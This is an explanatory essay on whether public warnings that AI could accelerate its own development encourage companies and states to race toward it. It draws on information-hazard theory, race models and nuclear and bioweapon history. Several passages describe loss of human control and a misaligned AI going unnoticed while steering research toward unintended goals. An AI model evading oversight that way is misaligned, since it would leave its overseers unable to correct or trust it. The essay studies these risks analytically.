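# Do warnings that AI could accelerate its own development encourage people to try it?

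## What is an attention hazard, and what are people being warned about?

An attention hazard is a risk that arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea, even one that anyone could already look up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) and illustrated it with biological weapons. Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) now raise the same worry. Researchers, campaigners and some of the companies that build AI have warned that AI systems may soon take over improving AI, that progress could then become extremely fast, and that people might lose control of the outcome. A company or government that hears this may conclude that it should build such systems before others do, and if enough of them reach that conclusion, the warning will have helped cause what it warned about.

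### Bostrom's hazards

Bostrom's broadest term, "information hazard", means a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these risks by the kind of information being spread. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be all that a capable team needs, because the team can work out the details itself. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough, because others then know that an attempt can succeed.

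An attention hazard can remain even when the data and the idea are already public. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker has to find out which would work best. If a country's experts talk mainly about defending against viruses, the attacker learns that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. The more accurately the experts identify their own side's greatest weakness, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. On this view, "it's already published" is a poor defence, because further discussion draws more attention to the idea.

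Trying to keep an idea quiet can also be risky, because clumsy suppression can draw attention to it. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. His paper catalogues ways in which knowledge could do harm, though he writes that one likes to believe that studying the gravest risks reduces them on balance. The catalogue gives a reason to ask whether warnings backfire, but it can't show whether they do, and the paper doesn't try to measure how common or serious information hazards are.

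Bostrom's attacker also wants to do damage, whereas an AI company that reads a warning may want to make profits, cure diseases, or keep a less scrupulous rival from winning. This difference matters less than it seems because, as Bostrom points out, one party's information can hurt another in any competition without anybody intending it.

The word "true" in his definition is harder to apply, because nobody yet knows whether the warnings about AI are true. According to an explainer written for the research group Convergence Analysis, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe, because a hazard is a risk and not a certainty. But if a warning is wrong, and AI cannot speed up its own development in the way described, the warning strictly falls outside Bostrom's definition. It could still do the same harm if people believe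 it. A company may spend heavily on automating its research and cut its safety tests to save time, and those tests stay cut even if the expected acceleration never comes.

### The loop

The argument behind the warnings goes back to a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

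People often quote this passage but tend to leave out two parts of the paper, as the documentary filmmaker James Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on the subject. One is Good's proviso that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make only if it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The other is the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The founding text of this discussion thus recommended building the machine soon and mentioned the danger in a proviso. Good later changed his mind. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat got from Good's longtime assistant, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", and that international competition would make it impossible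 to stop the machines from taking over.

Good's machine had to beat people at everything before the loop could start, but in the modern version AI only has to be good at AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides that research into levels. The lowest is engineering, which includes writing code, fixing bugs and managing large clusters of computers. The next is running experiments, followed by coming up with experiments and drawing conclusions from them. The highest is strategy, the choice of research directions and priorities.

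One trial shows where the line between the upper and lower rungs currently falls. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes giving a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The trial measured how much they could close the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, and they designed every experiment themselves. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

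Three terms for what might come next are easily confused. Automated AI research means AI systems designing, running and interpreting the experiments that improve AI. (Toner and colleagues use a similar phrase more loosely, for any use of AI that speeds up the work.) Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors, generation after generation. An intelligence explosion is a possible result of RSI, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. A developer could automate AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. Toner and colleagues describe a "fizzle", in which AI does more and more of the research but its capabilities level off anyway.

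Toner and colleagues give two reasons to worry about AI accelerating its own development. As AI does more of the research, people understand and oversee less of it, so a system with goals its makers never intended could go unnoticed or steer the research toward those goals. Faster progress also leaves everyone less time to notice trouble and respond, and much of the acceleration might happen in secret inside a company. The potential benefits are just as large, and it is hard to describe the danger vividly without describing them too. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. The dangers they list include new weapons and the seizure of power by whoever controls the AI, and the benefits include much longer healthy lives and great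 material abundance.

### Why it might run away, and why it might not

The main reason to expect a runaway is that software is easy to copy. A human researcher takes decades to raise and train. Once a developer has trained one AI system that does the job well, it can run many copies day and night, all working on a better version of the system. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute that is itself a warning, puts the computing power needed to train a model at 100 to 1,000 times what it takes to run one, so a company with enough computing power to train a model can run a great many copies. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper with authors from both universities and AI developers, estimates that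 automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

Limited computing power is one constraint on how fast AI could accelerate its own development. AI research depends on experiments, and experiments need chips, so a million automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this among the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone. The usual reply is that the automated researchers would be finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same hardware. How far this would make up for a shortage of chips is still in dispute.

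Diminishing returns could also stop the loop, which keeps going only if each improvement leads to another at least as big. If each improvement made researchers just productive enough to find another half its size, the gains would run 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total would never reach 2. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates from current data that the real loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

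The steps that people still do limit how much AI can speed up research. When one part of a process speeds up, the parts that don't speed up set the pace, which engineers call Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports a mild case, in which Claude writes so much code that human review has become the bottleneck. If AI did nine tenths of the research instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, the whole would go only ten times faster. That would still fit three years of progress into less than four months, which meets the definition of an intelligence explosion. The human steps could rule one out only if they made up much more than a tenth of the work, or grew as the rest shrank. Toner and colleagues also consider that second possibility. In their "expanding pie" scenario, people keep finding that progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make.

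In the most extreme version of the idea, AI capability grows toward infinity by a fixed date. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this cannot happen unless the time needed for each cycle of AI improvement shrinks rapidly toward zero. If every generation takes three months to build and train, a hundred generations take twenty-five years, however much each one improves on the last. Growth could still be faster than exponential, which would itself be quite alarming.

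Experts disagree about how likely AI is to accelerate its own development. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers in which 53% gave at least even odds to a feedback loop making technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed widely about the likelihood, and Toner and colleagues concluded that evidence may not settle the matter in advance, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence. For example, one camp sees an unsolved task as a permanent obstacle, while the other expects a breakthrough next year. People therefore have to respond to warnings before they know whether the warnings are correct, even now that, according to GovAI, Anthropic reports AI completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision.

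### Warnings, calls to race and announced targets

People arguing about whether "the talk" encourages a race often treat three kinds of statement as one. A warning is a public statement that AI may soon accelerate its own development and that this is dangerous. A call to race is a public statement that one's own side must reach such AI before a rival does. An announced target is a developer's statement that it intends to build such AI, usually by some date.

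Hastings-Woodhouse's article is a clear example of a warning. She also describes an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which suggests that AI systems helping to make smarter AI systems could give the United States a durable advantage over China. She reads the essay as an explicit argument for automating AI research, which would make it a call to race. Toner and colleagues cite a clear example of a target, OpenAI's stated goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

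Many real texts serve more than one of these purposes. In the same essay that warns of people losing control, Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, a figure that might appeal to investors. Anthropic also favours having the option of a coordinated slowdown, but cautions that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. Good's paper was mainly a call to build, but it also contained a warning.

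The distinction matters because the three have different causes and probably different effects. If money flows into automated research the week after a developer announces a target, that is little evidence about the effect of warnings. If a minister quotes a forecast of danger as a reason to outrun China, it matters a great deal whether the call to race was in the forecast or the minister added it.

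The claim to test is that warnings, compared with silence, bring automated AI research sooner or make the people who pursue it less careful. "Silence" means an imagined history in which the people who warn said nothing but everything else stayed the same, so developers still announced their targets and rivals still competed. The counterfactual effect of the warnings is the difference between that history and the real one. Warnings could also have the opposite effect, because they can persuade a developer to slow down or a government to regulate.

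A warning can also affect speed and care differently. It might bring the technology forward by six months but lead its builders to test it far more thoroughly, or it might leave the date unchanged but persuade them that they have no time for tests. The answer may also depend on how many warnings we imagine removing. Removing a single article from 2026, when developers discuss self-improving AI openly, would probably change very little. The effect could be much larger if we removed all sixty years of argument since Good, because some founders of today's AI companies grew up with that argument.

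## How could a warning speed up the thing it warns about?

People are unlikely to worry about AI accelerating its own development unless they believe it could happen. So a person who warns of an intelligence explosion has to argue that it is possible, could come soon and would be extraordinarily powerful, as well as that it is dangerous. A listener may take in the part about power and neglect the part about danger, particularly because power is easier to grasp.

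That matters more because whoever builds such AI first expects to keep much of the gain, while a disaster would fall on everyone. Developers therefore have less reason to heed the danger than to pursue the prize. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models three competing developers. A catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three. Each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, yet keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier, including a better chance of the commercial prize. In his illustrative numbers, the three take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff but still ignored harm to anyone else, they would take 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe. Gan took the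 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, so neither is a finding, but the gap between racing and the common rule is a result of his model.

In Gan's model, the prize raises the chance of catastrophe more than the shared harm does. The chance falls to 12% when Gan removes the contest for the prize but leaves the harm shared, and only to 33% when he keeps the prize but makes each developer count all the harm from its own research.

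The people who can act on a warning also differ from most who hear it. Building frontier AI takes rare skills and a great deal of money, and people who have spent years acquiring both for that purpose tend to find very powerful AI attractive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors may decide the outcome for everybody because each can go ahead alone. If a warning reaches a hundred people able to start an AI company and puts ninety-five of them off, the other five may still each start one.

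According to the asymmetric-audience argument, the people best placed to act on a warning are also those most tempted by what it describes. Motivated reasoning, the habit of finding grounds to believe what suits us, would make it easier for them to discount the danger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), itself a warning, mentions motivated reasoning as one possible factor. It also mentions people who want more intelligent AI to replace humanity, and the danger that worries others would hardly deter them.

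### What a listener might take away

A warning may convince some listeners that AI can accelerate its own development. It doesn't prove this the way a successful test proves that a bomb works, but it can be more persuasive than advertising. People discount a chief executive's prediction that his company's AI will soon improve itself because he has shares to sell, but a scientist who makes the same forecast with obvious dread is harder to dismiss. Bostrom also suggests that the amount of "buzz" around an idea is one indication of how promising it is, and warnings add to the buzz. Warnings should have the most influence while an idea is obscure, and by 2026 developers could judge feasibility from their own systems.

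Others may already have thought it possible and learn from the warning how much it would be worth. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* includes an estimate that human-level AI would have a net present value of around 10 quadrillion US dollars, which is orders of magnitude more than anyone has invested so far. The figure helps explain why investment could keep growing, but an investor might read it as a reason to join in. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) relays the criticism that talk of existential risk encourages investment and fuels global races, because it supports the view that AI will be extremely powerful. According to this criticism, well-meaning academics can end up promoting the interests of the companies they worry about. This is plausible, but the effect on investment could still have been very small.

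Even listeners with little interest in a technology may worry that a warning will lead others to pursue it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on a possible race between states to build superintelligence, describes a trust dilemma in which every state would prefer that all of them hold back, and will race only if it believes the others will. Public warnings can feed that belief, because each government knows that its rivals can read them too. The fear grows if people think the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind. They say China isn't obviously racing at present, but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes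 hold. That idea comes mainly from calls to race, so a warning would do the same damage only if listeners took it as a call to race.

One experiment gives this fear some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simplified AI race in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also added to the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. That risk could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers expected players to be more cautious when the risk could reach 90% than when it could reach 60%, but found no significant difference.

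The other player's behaviour mattered more. Other things being equal, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one, and players who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had found nothing, so someone should repeat the test. Still, AI developers should heed risk less than these players did, because each player bore all of their own risk, while developers would share theirs with everyone else.

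Warnings can also bring in people and money. Someone who becomes convinced that AI is the most consequential technology in history may want to work on it, or even start a company, and people were already worried about superintelligence when DeepMind and OpenAI began. In Gan's model, adding developers can make them all race harder. Two developers would each put 11% of their computing power into making AI more capable, three would each put in 50%, and four would each put in 95%, the model's maximum, because each additional rival is one more to take the prize from. Those figures assume that a newcomer adds competition without adding to the total hazard at a given pace. If each newcomer brings its own hazard, developers may race less hard, though overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Some recruits will go into safety research instead, where they may make AI development more careful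 without making it faster.

A warning could also speed up AI development through people who take it seriously, because the more dangerous they think AI is, the more they want someone careful to get there first. The researcher Katja Grace described their reasoning in a 2023 article for Time. They argue that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one may end up deciding everyone's future, so responsible people should move fast. A few months earlier, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she had set out a related objection from the blogger Scott Alexander, who worried that safety advocates would mostly slow down the United States and leave the lead to people elsewhere.

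Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would give the United States time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the leader also has to want to use the time that way, and that the Trump administration has said it is pursuing "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for whether the resulting AI would have the goals its makers intended. Any developer can also make the same argument for itself. If they all believe they are the careful one, more developers join the race and none of them slows down.

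### A contest between two players

Whether a warning increases or reduces effort depends on how far it shifts each of these beliefs. A small model with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off.

Two players compete to build AI that can improve itself. Player 1 puts in effort x₁ and player 2 puts in x₂. The winner gets a prize V, and each player's chance of winning is their share of the total effort. Each also expects to suffer harm h for every unit of effort that either of them puts in. Player 1 therefore receives, on average:

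V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁ − h·(x₁ + x₂)

Suppose player 1 adds a little effort. The expected winnings rise by V·x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² per extra unit, while the cost per extra unit is 1 for the effort itself plus h for the harm. Player 1 keeps adding effort until the two are equal. Player 2 faces the same calculation, so both settle on the same effort x, and the gain from an extra unit becomes V·x/(2x)², which simplifies to V/(4x). Setting that equal to 1 + h gives:

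x = V/(4(1 + h))

Suppose that before the warning, both players value the prize at 100 and expect no harm, so each puts in 25. The warning then convinces them that the prize is worth 300 and that every unit of effort by either player will do 1 unit of harm to both. Each now puts in 37.5, which is 50% more than before, even though each expects to suffer 75 in harm. If the warning had raised their estimate of the prize only to 150, each would have put in 18.75, which is 25% less than at the start. At 200, their effort would not have changed. In general, effort rises only if the warning multiplies V by more than it multiplies 1 + h.

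The shared harm matters a good deal in the first case. If each player also counted the harm to the other, a unit of effort would cost 3 instead of 2, and with a prize of 300 each would return to 25 units of effort. The formula leaves out harm to people outside the contest.

The formula also covers fear of a rival. If losing would leave a player worse off by L, the gap between winning and losing is V + L, which replaces V in the formula. A prize of 100 and a feared loss of 200 lead to the same 37.5 as a prize of 300. A speaker can therefore spur the players on just by persuading them that defeat would be terrible, without promising them anything.

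This contest assumes that the winner suffers some harm but keeps the prize, which favors the asymmetric-audience argument. Many warnings about losing control of AI instead describe a disaster in which the winner loses everything too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance a technology until they choose to stop, at the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. In one of their worked examples, the size of the prize doesn't affect when the firms stop, because a firm that thinks the prize is three times as large has three times as much to gain by going on and three times as much to lose. Their incentive to continue depends instead on how quickly profits grow as the technology improves and how much of the prize goes to whoever is ahead. With one set of values from their graphs, doubling the hazard halves the furthest point the race can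 reach. So a warning of total ruin should restrain developers more than a warning of lesser damage, provided they believe the ruin would include them.

Even then, each firm has to expect the other to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by the same two economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again. They race if the hazard is low enough and pace themselves if it is high enough. In between, either can happen, and two equally alarmed firms may race only because each expects the other to. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

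*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which teams choose how careful to be, rather than how fast to go as in all of the previous models. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of "enmity" towards each other, ranging from 0, where they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

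Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, their capabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. The paper's formula then gives a safety level of one half, and so a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, both teams take every precaution and the risk disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that if the two hostile teams learn how capable they both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. They call this an information hazard, but the information is about the teams' capabilities. They don't model news about the size of the prize or the danger, so their result applies to a warning only if it also reveals how far along each team is. The worry about public talk is closer to what they model as enmity between teams. A call to race would raise enmity, and so might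 a warning that left people more afraid of the other team than of the AI.

### Who else is listening

In the contest so far, only the competitors hear the warning. In reality regulators, voters, researchers and insurers hear it too, and most of them have no prize to win. One reader commenting on the explainer for Convergence Analysis remarked that whether information is hazardous seems to depend on the audience. With the prize at 300 and h at 1, a regulator who responded to the warning by charging each player 1 per unit of effort would reduce effort from 37.5 to 25. A charge of 2 would reduce it to 18.75, which is lower than before the warning.

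An insurer who believed the warning could do something similar by raising premiums or refusing cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives a reason to want such outside pressure. It predicts that fierce competition will make AI companies invest in preventing many kinds of accident, but it cites signs, such as reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, that they neglect catastrophic risks. Researchers can also press for restraint. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026, over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing frontier AI.

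It is harder to say how most listeners respond. Comparatively little work has examined how audiences update their beliefs when they hear these arguments, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports on a survey taken before and after a talk at Harvard. Some people may not respond at all. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers, who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence, are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An official who dismisses it has no reason to regulate it or race for it.

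The premise that the builder comes out ahead is also questionable. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that companies are racing but denies that this proves racing is good for them. She pictures rival groups, each rushing to haul a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies get one, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy agents. *The Manhattan Trap* makes a similar argument about states: the assumptions that might motivate the United States to race to superintelligence also imply that the race is extremely dangerous.

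A listener who believed the whole warning, and trusted others to believe it, would therefore have little reason to race. The asymmetric-audience argument works only if some people believe just half of the warning, or believe all of it but expect somebody else to race anyway. Both groups seem to exist. The players who took as many risks at 90% as at 60% behaved rather like the first group, and anyone who builds AI in order to beat a more reckless rival believes all of it.

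The audience for these warnings also changes over time. In 2005 the people who followed arguments about superintelligent machines were largely enthusiasts, who might start a company but couldn't regulate one. By 2026 the audience included governments, which can restrain developers or encourage them. A larger audience isn't necessarily more cautious. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But because the audience has changed, the reactions of a few future founders twenty years ago are a poor guide to the effect of the same warnings today.

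A warning also has less effect once everyone able to act has heard it. If the players already value the prize at 300, telling them so again changes nothing. But they may have absorbed the news about the prize long before the news about the danger, in which case further warnings would slow them down. With the prize fixed at 300, raising h from 1 to 2 cuts each player's effort from 37.5 to 25. At that stage, the concern is newcomers with the means to act, such as a government that has only just begun to pay attention, because they haven't yet heard about the prize.

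## Have warnings about other technologies led people to build them?

The worry about attention hazards draws heavily on the history of weapons. Physicists who feared a German atomic bomb helped to start the American one. A Soviet physicist then guessed that the Americans had a secret project because their journals had stopped publishing research on fission. Decades later, a leader of al-Qaeda wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons because Westerners had voiced concern about them. These events happened, but it is much less clear that the warnings, or the halt in publication, were decisive.

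### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. If a particle hitting a nucleus knocked out two more, each of those could hit another nucleus. The historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard feared the consequences from the start. He persuaded the British government to keep his patent secret, and in 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unimpressed, because they found scientific secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the versions he then had in mind. So Szilard's first warnings about the bomb didn't lead his colleagues to build one.

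In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough new neutrons, and he wanted physicists to keep secret whether this happened. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that a chain reaction might make extremely dangerous bombs possible, and that he might later cable to propose secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

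The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and, after some argument, held back their own papers. Szilard's friends won support for a wider pact from two prominent British physicists and from a rival group in Washington. Joliot refused. His team believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke it. They also thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. In their reply, they pointed out that an American news service had already reported on the Washington group's work. That report was about a harmless side effect, but its sensational headline about explosive chain reactions helped to defeat the attempt at secrecy.

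In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split, somewhat above the true figure of about 2.5. Many physicists now took chain reactions seriously. Some in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. Weart thinks the paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union. In Bostrom's terms this was mostly a data hazard, since a measurement persuaded people. Szilard's private warning to Joliot seems to have changed little, because Joliot was already working on the problem.

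Szilard had more success at keeping fission results secret in 1940. Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons and sustain a chain reaction. Columbia persuaded Fermi not to publish. German scientists got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee, without government involvement, to screen fission papers for American journals. Weart suggests that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The German project also had other troubles, and Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, mainly blame its failure on wrong priorities and poor management.

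### The letter to Roosevelt

While Szilard was trying to keep the idea of a bomb from Germany, he was also pressing it on the United States. He was concerned first with uranium ore. According to the Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020), he and two other Hungarian physicists approached Albert Einstein because they wanted to keep the Germans away from the mines of the Belgian Congo, and Einstein knew the Belgian queen. The letter that Einstein signed on 2 August 1939 went to President Franklin Roosevelt instead. It warned that the Nazis might be developing nuclear weapons and, as Time describes it, urged the United States to stockpile ore and begin work on its own. By the definitions used here for AI, it was a call to race as well as a warning. Unlike a published article, it was sent privately to a man who could order the work done.

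Roosevelt soon set up an advisory Uranium Committee, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says the letter was undoubtedly vital. The historian Alex Wellerstein is more sceptical. In *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014) he points out that Roosevelt had already heard about the possibility of fission, and that a similar committee might have started anyway. The committee achieved little. By early 1941 it had concluded that atomic bombs were feasible in theory but unlikely to arrive soon. Szilard recalled in *Answers to Questions* (1963) that Columbia got a $40,000 contract to develop the reactor he and Fermi had designed, and that the contract paid him $4,000 a year.

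According to Wellerstein, the real push came from Britain. The British government's MAUD committee had concluded that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought, and it sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to the United States to make sure they understood. In late 1941 he reached Vannevar Bush, a leading American science administrator, who took the work away from the Uranium Committee and sped it up. By late 1942 the work had become a full bomb-making programme.

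Wellerstein's version explains why the American effort mostly produced reports for two years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the letter was decisive. The letter may still have helped. Szilard believed he had played a key part in getting the government to fund the early reactor work, and without that money Bush might have had less to build on. But the warning that Germany might build a bomb influenced the United States much less than the technical judgement that a bomb was feasible.

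The warning also turned out to be wrong about Germany, which never came close to a bomb and had effectively fallen out of the race by 1943. The American programme continued anyway, and by 1945 Szilard was organising a petition among its scientists because he now feared what the United States would do with the weapon. This is probably the most worrying part of the story for anyone thinking about calls to race, because fear of a competitor can help to start a programme even if the competitor is failing, and the programme can continue after the fear has gone.

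### Flerov and the missing papers

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits on its own, noticed the new secrecy while serving in the armed forces. American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics, and he concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Joseph Stalin urging him to restart Soviet nuclear research, according to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. Flerov warned that if the West got the bomb first, there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* translates it.

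Flerov inferred from missing papers that a project existed, which is why people remember this as the case in which silence gave the secret away. But nobody knows whether Stalin ever saw Flerov's letter, so it may not have influenced him. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013) report in *Participation in the Atomic Project of the USSR* that the fate of the originals remains unclear, though one of Flerov's letters did reach Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of wartime science. They also report that Soviet intelligence had the text of a MAUD report by October 1941, six months before Flerov wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies had thus already obtained the British reasons for thinking the project would succeed.

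Soviet officials did not need the silence to get the idea, either. In February 1941 the physicist V. A. Maslov had written to the defence commissar about the need to organise work on atomic energy for military purposes. In his letter (1941), he based his case on recent research papers, most of them published abroad. The Soviet leadership had held back because it assumed that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit the intelligence reports with changing that assumption.

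In September 1942 the State Defense Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and to report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible (Decree No. 2352, Wilson Center archive). The effort remained small. Kovalchuk and colleagues put the staff of its main laboratory at about 100 people in 1944, including support workers. Stalin authorised a crash programme only in August 1945, after the United States bombed Hiroshima, and his scientists tested a bomb four years later. Officials were listening to scientists as well as spies, so Flerov may have brought the restart forward by a few months, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact estimate.

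American secrecy therefore hid technical details better than it hid the existence of a project. It kept the carbon result from the Germans, who needed it, but an observant lieutenant could still tell from the missing journal papers that something was going on. Their absence was noticeable only because such papers had appeared regularly before.

### The Zawahiri memo

The al-Qaeda case comes closest to an admission that warnings prompted a weapons programme. After the fall of the Taliban, the Wall Street Journal recovered a computer that the group had used. On it was a message about chemical and biological weapons that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to the military commander Mohammed Atef on 15 April 1999. Despite the weapons' extreme danger, Zawahiri wrote, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The fuller text, which 911plus reproduces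 from a book by the journalist Peter Bergen, shows that he meant the West had repeatedly expressed concern about how easy such weapons would be to make. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reports that the two men started a programme the next month, on a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

Taken at face value, this closely matches Bostrom's example of an attacker who learns from his enemy's experts which weapon to try. But al-Qaeda was already looking for weapons of this kind. Harmouch (2026) describes the group's longstanding ambition to acquire chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and mentions its ties to Pakistani nuclear scientists. Bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. The talk seems more likely to have steered an existing ambition towards a particular weapon than to have created the ambition.

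Zawahiri may also have exaggerated, since he was writing to a colleague whose support he needed, and the enemy's fear of a weapon is a good argument for getting one. Still, he had little reason to invent the point, and the programme's tiny size is not enough reason to dismiss it. Al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack, but a more capable group could have acted on the same warnings and done far more.

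### How far the cases carry over to AI

The warnings in these cases came before small efforts, and the large efforts followed strong evidence that the weapon would work. The Uranium Committee achieved little until the British analysis arrived, and Stalin's laboratory stayed small until Hiroshima. If AI follows the same pattern, a system that visibly does good research will attract far more money than an essay about what such a system might do. Small efforts can still matter later. When Stalin decided he wanted a bomb quickly, he already had a laboratory and a scientific director. If a warning inspires a few people to start an AI company, that company could matter in the same way years later.

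Warnings about AI also have a different audience. By Zawahiri's account, al-Qaeda had overlooked the weapons until others worried about them, and the American government needed at least some persuading. The leading AI developers already know the idea of automated AI research, and OpenAI has announced a date for it, so a warning can't reveal the idea to them. It might still introduce the idea to officials who haven't thought about it, which is why calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI look more like Einstein's letter than most warnings do.

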